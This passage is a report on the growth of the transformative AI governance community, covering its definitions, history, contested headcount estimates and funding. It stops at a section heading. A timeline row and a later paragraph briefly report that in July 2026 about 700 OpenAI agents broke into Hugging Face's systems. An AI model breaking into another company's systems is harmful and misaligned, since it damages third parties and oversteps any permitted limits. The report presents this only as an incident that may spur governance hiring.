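# The growth and fragmentation of the transformative AI governance community

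## What the community is and what it calls itself

Transformative AI governance is the study and shaping of the laws, institutions and norms that will determine how people build and use very powerful artificial intelligence. The people and organisations who do this work ("the community") include academics, think-tank staff, company policy teams, officials, campaigners and the donors who pay many of them. They disagree about a great deal, but they share the belief that AI could change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, and that somebody should work out the rules in advance.

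As AI systems improved, the stakes looked higher and more people began working on transformative AI governance. Members of this community nonetheless report that they lack a clear picture of their own field. Matthijs Maas wrote in *Advanced AI governance* (2023) that the community had become established as the stakes became clearer, but that both insiders and outsiders lacked clarity about its research programmes. A year earlier Maas, whose background is in governance and international law, had written more bluntly that many researchers did not know what their colleagues were working on or which assumptions had led them to it.

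### Transformative AI and AI governance

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy described AI that would bring about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In 2022, Maas defined AI as transformative if it has extreme and practically irreversible effects on the long-term path of society, whether through upheaval on the scale of the industrial revolution, risks to humanity's survival, or both.

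Other writers define transformative AI differently. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford, Allan Dafoe (2018) required only that AI could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. He thought such a wide definition would let researchers join the broader conversation about AI, but might distract them from the largest effects. He accepted that risk partly because large changes can start small, noting that most people who saw the first steam engines would not have thought them revolutionary. Maas (2023), in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, collected several definitions, including a much stricter one that requires software that multiplies the world economy's growth rate by ten. AI that upset nuclear deterrence without affecting growth would not meet that definition, but would be a central case under Dafoe's.

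Maas points out that, under all such definitions, observers may not be able to confirm that a system is transformative until it has spread through the economy, which is late for anyone who wants to regulate it.

"Governance" is broader than government. Dafoe (2019) gave the word two meanings in the lecture slides *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*. Descriptively, it covers the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws. Normatively, it means a good set of such processes, one that is effective, legitimate, inclusive and able to adapt. Dafoe's agenda had already distinguished AI governance, which deals with the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use AI, from AI safety, which deals with the technical question of how to build it.

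In 2022, Maas defined long-term AI governance as the study and shaping of local and global governance systems that affect the research, development, deployment and use of existing and future AI, in ways that improve outcomes for society into the long-term future. His 2023 definition of advanced AI governance has nearly the same wording, but its aim is to help the world choose what role advanced AI will have in its future and manage the transition. The later definition therefore doesn't require a commitment to the distant future. Both definitions include "study and shaping", so a lobbyist who gets a clause into a bill practises AI governance as much as a professor who writes about it. Both also cover existing AI.

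### Who belongs

Broadly defined, the community includes university centres, independent think tanks, policy teams inside AI companies, advocacy groups, foundations, and government bodies such as the AI safety institute that the United States set up within its standards agency. Maas's survey of terms describes researchers, policy practitioners and activists united by a shared view of the stakes. Working at one of these organisations does not necessarily make someone a member, since a think tank or company may have only a few staff who think about transformative AI.

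Some people define the community by motive, using "longtermist" AI governance to mean work by people whose main concern is AI's effect on the very long-term future. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff instead define a sector by purpose and funding, as the actors and organisations that try to reduce extreme AI risks through and with private philanthropy. They treat AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on matters such as bias and accountability, as a separate but related movement, and acknowledge that this rough division misdescribes many individuals on both sides.

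Maas draws it by usefulness. For his literature review he declined to police the edges of the field, and asked of each piece of research whether it helps answer part of the governance puzzle. The author's politics, moral outlook and vocabulary did not matter. A work qualified if it met any one of four conditions:

- It deals explicitly with the governance of future, potentially transformative AI.
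- It deals with today's AI, and at least some of its authors care about the implications for later systems.
- It deals with today's AI for unrelated reasons, but offers lessons that the community could use.
- It deals with some other technology or issue altogether, and again offers such lessons.

The last condition covers a history of arms control by someone who has never thought about AI. That suits a literature review, because a reader who wants to know how inspection regimes fail has no reason to care about the historian's motives. But Maas's rule classifies writings, so it works poorly for a membership list. A person can write something the community needs without belonging to it in any ordinary sense. The motive rule identifies people who recognise one another, but it excludes useful colleagues and requires knowing their private reasons. Any headcount of the community depends on which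 rule is used.

Dafoe took the inclusive side. In a passage that Maas quotes, he argued that the field should welcome varied motives and perspectives, because the missing part of a solution to any one problem might come from almost any discipline or policy area.

### From an Oxford agenda to a mainstream subject

People worried about powerful AI before they studied how to govern it. Campos and Schiff trace the worry to two organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, at first to hasten artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at any intellectual task. By 2005 the institute had turned to the danger AGI might pose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study threats to human survival, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* drew wider public attention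 to the dangers of powerful AI. Both groups concentrated on the technical problem of giving a machine the right goals.

Dafoe, a political scientist, asked what governments, companies and publics would do in the meantime. CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, an undated notice for a talk at Stanford, shows him working on the question while he was still an assistant professor at Yale with an Oxford affiliation. He circulated a first draft of his agenda in July 2017 and released version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. He wrote it for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize extreme stakes, including many in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. He wrote that scholarly attention to the subject "remains negligible".

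The agenda divides the field into three clusters, which Dafoe explained by comparison with building a new city. Research on the *technical landscape* covers what AI systems could do and when, much as a builder would study the price and strength of steel. Research on *AI politics* covers the rival interests of firms, states and citizens, who might race one another into danger; their counterparts in the city are developers, residents and businesses. Research on *ideal governance* corresponds to drawing up the master plan. Dafoe named four routes to catastrophe: dictatorships that AI makes impossible to dislodge, war between great powers, superhuman systems with the wrong goals, and competition so fierce that everyone gives up what they value to keep up. He declined to rank the questions and thought researchers should specialise according to their skills and interests. This was sensible advice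 for a small group, but it also made the field likely to spread in many directions.

Contemporary accounts confirm that the field was new. Creighton (2018) referred to the "early moments of this movement" in *Governing AI*, a Future of Life Institute article published three days after the agenda. In the *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe wrote that the field was in its infancy and developing rapidly. His Center for the Governance of AI was then part of Bostrom's institute and received funding from Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute.

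In 2022, Maas dated the start of the field's development to Dafoe's agenda and found that the field still had only a small pool of active researchers at a handful of institutions. It then developed faster. Campos and Schiff describe how it moved from niche to mainstream in the 2020s, after generative AI reached the public. In 2023, the British government held an AI Safety Summit about "frontier AI". By one contested count, the community grew from about a hundred people in 2022 to about five hundred in 2025.

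### A succession of names

The community has changed its name several times, but the old names are all still in some use. The title of Dafoe's 2019 slides includes "strategy", "policy" and "governance". "Strategy" suggests large questions about priorities, "policy" suggests concrete measures, and "governance" can include company practices and professional norms as well as law.

The community used "transformative" to specify which AI it meant. Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI used the word to describe its mission in *About us*, referring to systems whose long-term impacts might be as profound as the industrial revolution. The term describes the size of a system's effects without specifying how the system works.

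"Long-term" and "longtermist" brought in a moral outlook, longtermism, which holds that effects on the far future deserve great weight in what people do now. A researcher who adopted the "longtermist" label was stating a motive as well as a topic. "Long-term" on its own was ambiguous, since it could refer to AI that is decades away or to present AI with lasting effects, and people who used it generally meant both. *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (Maas 2022) has "Transformative" in its title but still uses "Long-term AI Governance community" in its text. The newer name is easier to accept, because a reader can think AI will be enormously important without holding any view about the far future. The work itself hardly changed, and Maas's later survey of terms lists the same sentence as a definition of both "transformative AI governance" and "long-term AI governance".

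By 2023 Maas preferred the word "advanced", which Dafoe had used in 2018 for systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those of the day. The word suits a mixed group because it commits its users to very little, but it would work poorly in a statute because the baseline changes every year.

Officials wanted a term for the most capable models that companies were already building, and the British summit popularised "frontier". The term reflected a shift in subject from a future machine to a present industry. Writers dispute its meaning and have defined a frontier model in three incompatible ways: by the computing power used to train it, by its ability relative to the best existing models, or by specific dangerous capabilities. Maas warns that a purely relative test would release a harmful model from scrutiny as soon as a more capable one appeared. Computing thresholds also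 become outdated. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed processing speed, and officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade.

Maas found 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI alone. Some of that variety is healthy in a field that draws on many disciplines. He does not try to impose a single term, but he suggests that the community may eventually have to commit to some. For now, a newcomer who searches for one term will miss work that uses another.

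### Legibility, clarity, consensus and coherence

That newcomer has a problem of *legibility*, meaning how easily people inside or outside the community can find out who is working on what, and on which assumptions. A directory of names and projects would solve only part of it. Two researchers might both propose licences for AI developers, one because they expect dangerous systems within three years and the other because they think a modest law today will set a useful precedent for decades. Their papers may look alike, and a reader who does not know the reasoning cannot tell that new evidence about the pace of AI would undermine only one of the proposals.

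Poor legibility creates *research debt*, the effort that newcomers must make because nobody has digested, organised or explained the existing work. Dafoe warned in 2018 that getting up to speed could take several months. Maas wrote his literature review partly to reduce that debt. The review sorts research into work on problems, options and proposals. He guessed that it captured at best about 70 per cent of the work on many questions, and probably less, because much of the important material is unpublished.

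Knowing what everyone in the community is doing would not settle what they should do. People who complain that the field lacks direction tend to conflate three things, which Maas distinguished in his 2022 project. He left open which of them the community needs.

*Strategic clarity* means having at least one grounded account of the problem that shows which actions would help. Someone who believes that developers can reach the most capable systems only with vast amounts of computing power has such an account, and can act on it by regulating chips and data centres. Even if the belief turns out to be false, it connects a view of the technology to a policy, unlike a general conviction that AI is dangerous.

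*Strategic consensus* means that nearly everyone in the community shares the same account. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares three candidates: cooperative development between countries, a strategic advantage for one side, and a global moratorium. Consensus would exist if, for example, nearly everyone favoured the moratorium and understood the danger in the same way. The comparison suggests why it does not exist, since the ranking depends on how soon transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe, and people disagree about both. Maas sketched fifteen perspectives in 2022, including a sceptical one and one left blank for views he had missed. One reader replied that he identified with ten of them, so they are not fifteen separate factions. People outside this community have also struggled to agree. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the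 United Nations agency for telecommunications, records a participant's complaint that at least five years of discussion had produced no agreement on the right model for governing AI.

*Strategic coherence* means only that different groups' actions do not seriously undermine one another, whether or not the groups agree. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, found that better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable under almost every vision of how things could go well, so groups with opposed plans can all press for it. But a larger American lead over China looks less valuable to anyone who hopes to preserve an international balance of power. If one group lobbies Washington to widen the lead while another tries to build an agreement that depends on that balance, each makes the other's strategy harder to carry out, even if both strategies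 are clear.

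## How large the community has become

Nobody keeps a register of the community, so its size can only be estimated. The best-known figures, about a hundred people in 2022 and about five hundred in 2025, both come from Stephen McAleese, who published them on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where many members of the community discuss their work. The later figure comes from his *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which covers the whole AI safety field. He estimated about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical research and about 500 in "non-technical" work. Several part-time workers can make up one FTE, so 500 FTEs may mean rather more than 500 people.

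The non-technical category includes policy, governance and advocacy, as well as some forecasting and grantmaking. It is the closest thing to a headcount of the transformative AI governance community, although McAleese did not design it as one.

### How McAleese made the count

McAleese looked for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and compiles reports. He then estimated how many people worked at each one from its website, team page, LinkedIn and published work, and said in the LessWrong discussion that each final number was "an intuitive guess". Many of the organisations also do unrelated work, so he had to guess what fraction of their staff worked on AI safety.

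His table of non-technical organisations has 45 entries and 489 FTEs. He later raised the totals in his text to 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, but did not add the four new names to the published table.

The 45 entries are guesses, and 29 of them are multiples of five. Four organisations make up nearly 30 per cent of the total: the European Union's AI Office, which McAleese put at 50 FTEs, the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at 40, and the UK AI Security Institute and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge at 25 each. The median entry is eight FTEs. If McAleese overestimated the four largest by half, the correct total would be about 50 FTEs lower.

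McAleese's 2022 estimate used a much shorter list of twelve named organisations and allowed for ten people elsewhere. It came to 86 people, with a range of 41 to 203, and he rounded it up to 100. One reader argued at the time that about 55 was closer, because organisations such as Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had few staff focused on AI safety. McAleese lowered several entries in response, but kept CSET at ten.

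### Why his figures give different growth rates

McAleese's two separate estimates, 100 and 489, imply an increase of nearly 400 in three years, or about 70 per cent a year. But he also plotted the number of non-technical FTEs in every year from 2010 to 2025, and found that a straight line fits the points well, with some acceleration around 2023. The line that best fits his published table rises by about 33 FTEs a year, or about 100 in three years.

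The graph understates recent growth because McAleese had only a present-day headcount for each organisation and applied it to every year since the organisation's founding. The graph therefore shows GovAI with 40 FTEs from 2018 onwards, although McAleese had put it at ten in 2022. It also shows DeepMind with ten people working on governance in 2010, the year it started. A LessWrong reader who remembered the field in 2015 told McAleese that his technical total for that year was too high. He agreed and suggested that it might be more realistic to assume each organisation started with one person and grew evenly, though this would misrepresent organisations that expanded quickly and then stopped.

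The assumption makes a large difference. Adding up the table in McAleese's way gives 294 FTEs in 2022, almost three times what he estimated at the time, and growth of only 18 per cent a year since then. If we instead assume that each organisation started with one person and grew evenly, the same table gives about 158 FTEs in 2022 and growth of 46 per cent a year.

The 70 per cent figure has the opposite fault, because it compares a short list with a long one. All twelve organisations that McAleese named in 2022 are on the 2025 list, and together they grew from 76 FTEs to 166. Another 13 organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and The Future Society, already existed in 2022 but were not on his earlier list. Their 128 FTEs in 2025 account for nearly a third of the apparent increase. The remaining 20 organisations, with 195 FTEs, date from 2023 or later.

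A longer list can produce both results. All 18 of The Future Society's FTEs count as growth since 2022 when McAleese compares his two totals, but his graph places them in 2014, the year he gives for the organization's founding, so they add nothing to growth after that.

| Basis for the comparison | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's two separate estimates | 100 | 489 | 70% |
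| 2025 list, present headcount from the founding year | 294 | 489 | 18% |
| 2025 list, even growth from one person | 158 | 489 | 46% |
| The twelve organisations on both lists | 76 | 166 | 30% |

For the community as a whole, the most plausible of these assumptions is that each organisation grew evenly from one person, which implies that the community roughly tripled in three years. As a cross-check, the 13 organisations missing from the earlier list would have had about 60 FTEs in 2022 if they grew evenly. Adding those to the 76 McAleese counted at the time gives a little under 140, which implies a similar growth rate of about 53 per cent a year. Using his original range of 41 to 203, growth could be anywhere from 34 to 128 per cent a year, so neither result is precise.

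McAleese's revised text gives another rate, about 30 per cent a year, which he attributes to his linear models. But linear growth has no constant percentage rate, since adding 33 people a year is 66 per cent growth for a field of 50 and only 7 per cent for a field of 489. His figure does match the average compound rate across his graph, from one organisation and ten FTEs in 2010 to 49 organisations and 500 FTEs in 2025. It therefore depends heavily on the ten people at DeepMind in 2010, who are on the graph only because of the assumption about headcounts.

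### When the organisations appeared

Founding dates are firmer evidence than headcounts because readers can check most of them. The totals below use the founding dates in McAleese's table and count each organisation's FTEs at their 2025 level.

| By the end of | Organisations | Their FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 | 114 |
| 2022 | 25 | 294 |
| 2023 | 32 | 382 |
| 2024 | 43 | 478 |
| September 2025 | 45 | 489 |

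The number of organisations founded each year rose from an average of three between 2018 and 2022 to an average of nine in 2023 and 2024. The growth rate of the total changed little, from about 20 per cent a year between 2017 and 2022 to about 22 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. Even a constant growth rate adds more organisations each year as the total rises.

Much of the recent increase came from governments. The UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the American centre for AI standards account for 85 of the 184 FTEs, almost half, at organisations dated 2023 or 2024.

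The dates also have problems. McAleese gives 2024 for the much older Machine Intelligence Research Institute, because he lists it here for its advocacy and separately for its older technical research. But he dates DeepMind from the company's founding, whether or not it employed anyone to work on policy then. His non-technical table, unlike his technical one, has no column for closures, and a search in 2025 tends to find organisations that still exist. Both make the early years look emptier than they were, and so exaggerate growth. The count of two for 2025 is biased the other way, because McAleese was writing in September and new organisations take time to become visible.

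### Who the count misses and who it should leave out

The most general criticism came from Ben, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a technical safety group. He argued that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people who work on AI safety, and so had missed researchers who spend most of their time on the subject at other institutions. Ben had first-hand knowledge of this only in technical research at universities, but expected it to be true elsewhere. He accepted that some staff at safety organisations do other work, but thought the resulting overcount was smaller than the undercount. He also said that McAleese's figure of ten FTEs for CHAI was far too low, and would have put it at 18.

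McAleese agreed that he was using employment at these organisations as a proxy for the size of the field. The proxy probably works worse for governance than for technical research. A law professor who writes about liability for AI developers, or an official who drafts export controls, may never join a specialist organisation. Both would belong to the community under Maas's test of usefulness, but a web search for AI safety organisations would not find them.

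Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works at the Leverhulme Centre, thought McAleese had counted too many people at broad institutes. The table lists 25 FTEs at the centre, but its research ranges widely across governance, ethics and the humanities, and he guessed that perhaps a quarter of it was relevant to transformative AI. He expected the same problem at the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese replied that he might have overestimated some organisations and could lower the figure. Counting only a quarter of the FTEs at these two institutes and at the similarly broad AI Now Institute would remove about 40 FTEs from the total.

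Ó hÉigeartaigh also questioned including only some of the leading developers. He could see a case for including all of them or none. The published table of non-technical organisations lists ten FTEs each for OpenAI and DeepMind but has no entry for Anthropic, Meta or xAI. McAleese said he would add more companies.

Ben noticed that many Chinese groups were missing from the technical list, including some that call themselves AI safety organisations. The governance list also looks thin on China. It includes four organisations based there, with 35 FTEs between them, or about 7 per cent of the total. McAleese did not say whether he had searched in Chinese.

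Another reader was surprised not to find Good Ancestors, Pour Demain or the Centre for Future Generations, three policy organisations. McAleese answered that he had never come across them in his search. Several better-known names are also absent from the table, including:

- IAPS, the think tank whose study of strategic visions appears in the previous section
- the Institute for Law & AI
- the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical experts in American government
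- the RAND Corporation, the Center for a New American Security and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, three general think tanks with staff who study advanced AI
- Anthropic's policy team.

With the reader's three, that makes ten missing organisations. If each had eight FTEs, the median in McAleese's table, they would add 80 to the total. Another commenter thought dozens of organisations doing at least some relevant work were missing. Two dozen organisations of the median size would add about 190 FTEs. Some of the missing organisations may be among the four McAleese added later, but those four raised his total by only 11.

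McAleese's 2025 analysis put the number of technical researchers in 2016 at more than 100, while his 2022 version put it at fewer than 50. One LessWrong reader argued that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years, the true present number is probably 50 to 100 per cent higher than his estimate. For governance, that would mean between about 730 and 980 FTEs. McAleese replied that he had added organisations, but had also stopped assuming that each one grew gradually, which by itself raises the figures for earlier years. The revision is therefore weak evidence for an undercount that large.

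### Other measures

McAleese also counted people who list "AI governance" as an interest on their Google Scholar profiles. He found 45 in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, growth of about 88 per cent a year. This method requires no list of organisations or guesses about headcount, but it depends on what people choose to call their work. Someone who had studied the subject for years as "AI policy" or "technology law" could easily add the new label, and ChatGPT gave many academics a reason to do so. The label also covers work on matters such as corporate compliance or bias in hiring software, by people who may have no interest in transformative AI. The count misses most campaigners, lobbyists and officials, who have little use for a Scholar profile. The rise is good evidence that the subject became more popular in universities, but it cannot show how many of the people counted belong to this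 community.

80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, gives a larger estimate for the AI safety field as a whole, of a few thousand people working on major AI risks. Its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* cites McAleese's total of 1,100 but says this may be an undercount, because it includes only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. That description is not quite right, since the total includes institutes such as Ada Lovelace and AI Now, which do not present themselves that way. Qureshi (2026) repeated the 80,000 Hours estimate in February in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, and noted that a single environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

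Neither article divides the few thousand people into technical and governance work. If governance makes up about 45 per cent, as in McAleese's figures, a total of 2,000 to 3,000 people would include 900 to 1,350 working on governance. That is roughly twice McAleese's governance figure, and it uses a much looser definition of who counts.

A third 80,000 Hours article, *AI safety fieldbuilding*, describes an increase from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to more than a thousand in 2025. This is not independent confirmation of rapid growth, because the later figure comes from McAleese. The earlier one comes from an estimate by Benjamin Todd, who used a different method, and the table of founding dates shows how large the difference is. McAleese's yearly graph shows 114 people in non-technical work alone in 2017.

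Nobody appears to have repeated McAleese's count in 2026. The nearest thing in the press is Parmy Olson's March 2026 column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, which suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people at most, about a tenth of what 80,000 Hours had estimated a month earlier. Olson was roughly estimating safety staff at AI companies, so her figure is of little use for counting people in think tanks, governments or campaign groups.

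### Growth compared with the AI industry

Far more people build AI than work on its governance. CSET estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States worked on AI development in March 2026. It counted only people who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems, and excluded the much larger number who use AI tools in other jobs. On McAleese's figures, there are about a thousand American developers for every person in AI governance worldwide.

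The ratio exaggerates the imbalance in one respect, because most of those developers work on ordinary commercial systems and only a small minority build the advanced models that worry the governance community. A comparison with one leading company avoids that problem. OpenAI had about 3,000 employees in 2025, roughly six times McAleese's figure for all of non-technical AI safety.

It is harder to say which side is growing faster. A LessWrong reader compared McAleese's 21 per cent annual growth in technical safety FTEs with signs that work on making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year, and thought governance was growing more slowly than technical safety. The reader relied on the graph that puts present headcounts in past years, which hides recent growth in governance. On the assumption of even growth from one person, governance expanded by 46 per cent a year after 2022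 and may have kept pace with the industry. But the leading companies grew faster than the industry. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021, and its staff grew by nearly 80 per cent a year over the next four years. 80,000 Hours also believes that the AI industry is growing faster than AI safety in both staff and funding.

Demand for AI developers has remained high. CSET counted 331,445 American job postings for AI development in 2025, about a fifth of all such postings since 2010. Even if AI governance and AI development grew at the same percentage rate, the difference in their sizes would increase every year because AI development started out much larger.

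### A defensible range

Correcting McAleese's total for the three broad institutes lowers it to about 450 FTEs. Adding the ten missing organisations raises it to about 530, and if two dozen were missing instead of ten, it would be about 640. A fair estimate for September 2025 is therefore 500 to 650 FTEs at organisations an informed searcher could identify. The estimate should start nearer 450 if it excludes staff of the British, European and American government bodies because civil servants may not share the community's concerns. Including academics, officials and company staff scattered across other institutions could reasonably bring it to 1,000 or somewhat more.

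The community is probably larger now. If it has grown since then at 30 per cent a year, the rate for the twelve organisations on both of McAleese's lists, the central range would be about 650 to 850 FTEs in late 2026. This estimate extrapolates from a small group of established organisations, and a new count could easily show that it is wrong.

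## Why the community grew so fast

A new job in AI governance usually follows a chain of events. When something makes powerful AI look nearer or more dangerous, the press, ministers and company executives notice and want advice. A government or a donor pays for it, a training programme prepares people to give it, and an organisation hires them. Growth can stall at any point, for example if there is too little money to create posts or too few trained people to fill them.

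The evidence is best for the earliest causes, such as summits and laws, whose dates anyone can check. Funding totals involve some guesswork. The evidence on hiring comes mostly from interviews and from training organisations, which have a stake in the findings.

### Events that raised the stakes

AI researchers were trying to draw attention to the risks of AI long before most people had used a chatbot. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) identifies a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico as a landmark. A second conference, at Asilomar in California two years later, produced principles that several thousand AI researchers signed, and other groups published more than a dozen similar sets. Researchers also set up new centres and contributed to over 30 national and international AI strategies, so governments were taking advice on AI before ChatGPT made it a common topic of conversation.

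| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asks developers to pause work on more powerful systems for six months |
| May 2023 | Leading AI researchers sign a statement on extinction risk, organised by the Center for AI Safety |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
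| November 2023 | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and announces an AI Safety Institute, which it later renames the AI Security Institute |
| 2024 | The European Union adopts its AI Act and opens the AI Office; California's governor vetoes a bill that would have required developers to assess risks |
| 2025 | President Trump rescinds Biden's order; California and New York pass their own laws on advanced AI |
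| July 2026 | OpenAI agents break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |

Some of these events, such as the extinction statement, changed what people thought. Others, such as the founding of the British institute, created jobs directly. The institute recruited technical specialists from leading AI companies, and Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits it with inspiring a network of similar bodies in other countries.

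Political interest has not risen steadily. Alexander Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, saw less appetite for AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023. Berger, who runs the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), cited the Californian veto and a series of United States Senate forums on AI that led to no meaningful legislation. The European Union also prepared to weaken and delay parts of its AI Act, as Transformer later reported. But the new institutes and offices stayed open and kept their staff after politicians turned to other issues.

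The incidents of 2026 came too late to explain the community's measured growth, because McAleese's count of the field dates from September 2025. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face in July. An event like that may well lead to more hiring.

### How new rules create posts

New government agencies create jobs directly. The British government allotted £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI institute. In May 2024 the European Commission announced that the AI Office would employ more than 140 people. McAleese counted only 50 of the office's full-time-equivalent staff as part of the governance field, which is plausible because the office also promotes the use of AI in European industry.

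A new law creates jobs less directly, but in more places. Developers have to employ people who can comply with it, regulators have to employ people who can check that they do, and both look for outside experts when the legal text is vague. The AI Act, for example, imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" but leaves open what they must do in practice, so drafters had to write a Code of Practice with the details.

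GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes how this affected one think tank. Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, served as a vice-chair in drafting the code. Other staff advised the Commission's research service on the scope of the Act, and a colleague began work on another code, on telling people when they are dealing with AI. GovAI expects its risk management team to focus much of its work in 2026 on how companies can comply with new rules in California, New York and the European Union. This includes how to audit a developer and how a company should take account of the danger from a competitor's model.

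GovAI also reports a growing number of requests for expert advice, both from AI companies writing safety policies and from government bodies writing public policy, but it gives no figure. A figure would strengthen the claim, because an organisation that depends on donations has reason to emphasise demand for its work. In the same year, GovAI grew from about 30 full-time staff to 40, and its research team grew from 11 people to 17. This shows that it had money to hire, but a donor might have funded the expansion even if requests had not increased.

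Governments also borrow staff from research organisations. GovAI has sent staff on secondment to the British technology ministry and to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, where two of them supported a unit that studies future developments. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, argues that government bodies are usually short of expertise and staff. Secondments ease this shortage and give researchers experience that makes it easier for a ministry to hire them later.

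### The funders

Governments and companies pay their own staff, but most of the rest of the community depends on a small number of donors. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the EA Forum, lists eleven, which together gave about $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and may give about $1.8 billion in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
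| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |

The figures for 2026 are especially uncertain. The compiler estimated Longview's by doubling the increase in its reported total over the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $130 million in grants by the time of the estimate. Some money also appears twice, because Coefficient Giving funds organisations that make grants of their own.

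Even so, one funder, Coefficient Giving, provided nearly three-quarters of the 2025 total. Most of its money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It also employs about 70 of the roughly 110 people who work on AI safety at the eleven funders. If the forecasts for 2026 are right, its share will fall to a little over half, even though its giving will more than double.

Coefficient Giving has supported work on AI safety and governance since 2015, when few other philanthropists were interested. In 2016, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. In *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, Vasco Grilo (2022) examined the funder's grants database four months before ChatGPT appeared. He found that its annual AI grants had been rising by about $9 million a year, with large swings around the trend, and projected $105 million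 for 2025. The actual figure was nearly four times as high. The two totals may not cover exactly the same kinds of grant, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Spending rose unevenly in between. According to *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, the funder's grants for technical research fell from a peak in 2022 to $28 million in 2024, 68 per cent of which went to evaluations and benchmarks. The decline was probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the public database must have been missing some grants. Evaluations and benchmarks account for about $19 million of the 2024 total, but Berger reported spending roughly $25 million that year on benchmarks for AI agents alone.

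These totals combine technical research with governance, and no funder appears to publish yearly figures for governance alone. GovAI's budget allows a rough estimate. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024. It had the equivalent of about 55 full-time people, including its three-month fellows, at a cost of around $215,000 each. McAleese's list has about 400 full-time equivalents working on governance outside the three large government bodies. At GovAI's cost per person, they would cost about $85 million a year, or about 15 per cent of what the eleven funders gave. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because GovAI's spending included furnishing a new London office, and universities, companies and other foundations pay for many of the people on McAleese's list.

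Governance funding has become easier to apply for. Berger's governance team issued its first open call for proposals in 2024, covering six subjects. In the round that closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* offered grants typically of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. At GovAI's costs, $200,000 a year would pay for about one person, and $2 million would support a think tank of nine. After the deadline, Coefficient Giving said it expected its governance giving to keep growing in 2026, but that more of its staff would look for important gaps themselves instead of waiting for applicants.

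### Money from AI company employees

The next large source of money may be the staff of the AI companies. Many of them own shares, which they will be able to sell more freely when their employers list on a stock exchange. In *The Flood*, a 2026 essay on American AI politics, Anton Leicht expects the listings to make many people who care about AI safety very rich within months. He thinks many will want to spend some of that money on changing government policy.

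Leicht does not estimate how much the employees will give. A reliable estimate would be hard to make because the amount depends on share prices, how soon employees may sell, and how many still want to donate once they can. Their views also differ widely. Some would keep the most advanced systems inside the companies that build them, while others believe that releasing systems gradually to the public is the only way to learn how to make them safe. Some want governments to nationalise the developers.

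Leicht is more worried about who will receive the money. Only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington have the staff, legal structure and reputation to use large political donations. A new organisation can't acquire these quickly, since it needs senior people whom politicians trust and time to test its message. He therefore urges prospective donors to commit before the listings, so that others can start building organisations for them to fund. He acknowledges that he has a stake in the argument, because the existing groups opposed a federal AI bill he liked.

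A Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district shows how hard it is to spend money well. Supporters of AI safety spent $19 million on behalf of Alex Bores, and a rival network backed by parts of the AI industry spent heavily against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start. Most of a campaign budget goes on advertising and consultants, so even a very large sum spent on politics can create few lasting jobs in governance.

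### How a fellowship turns a graduate into a candidate

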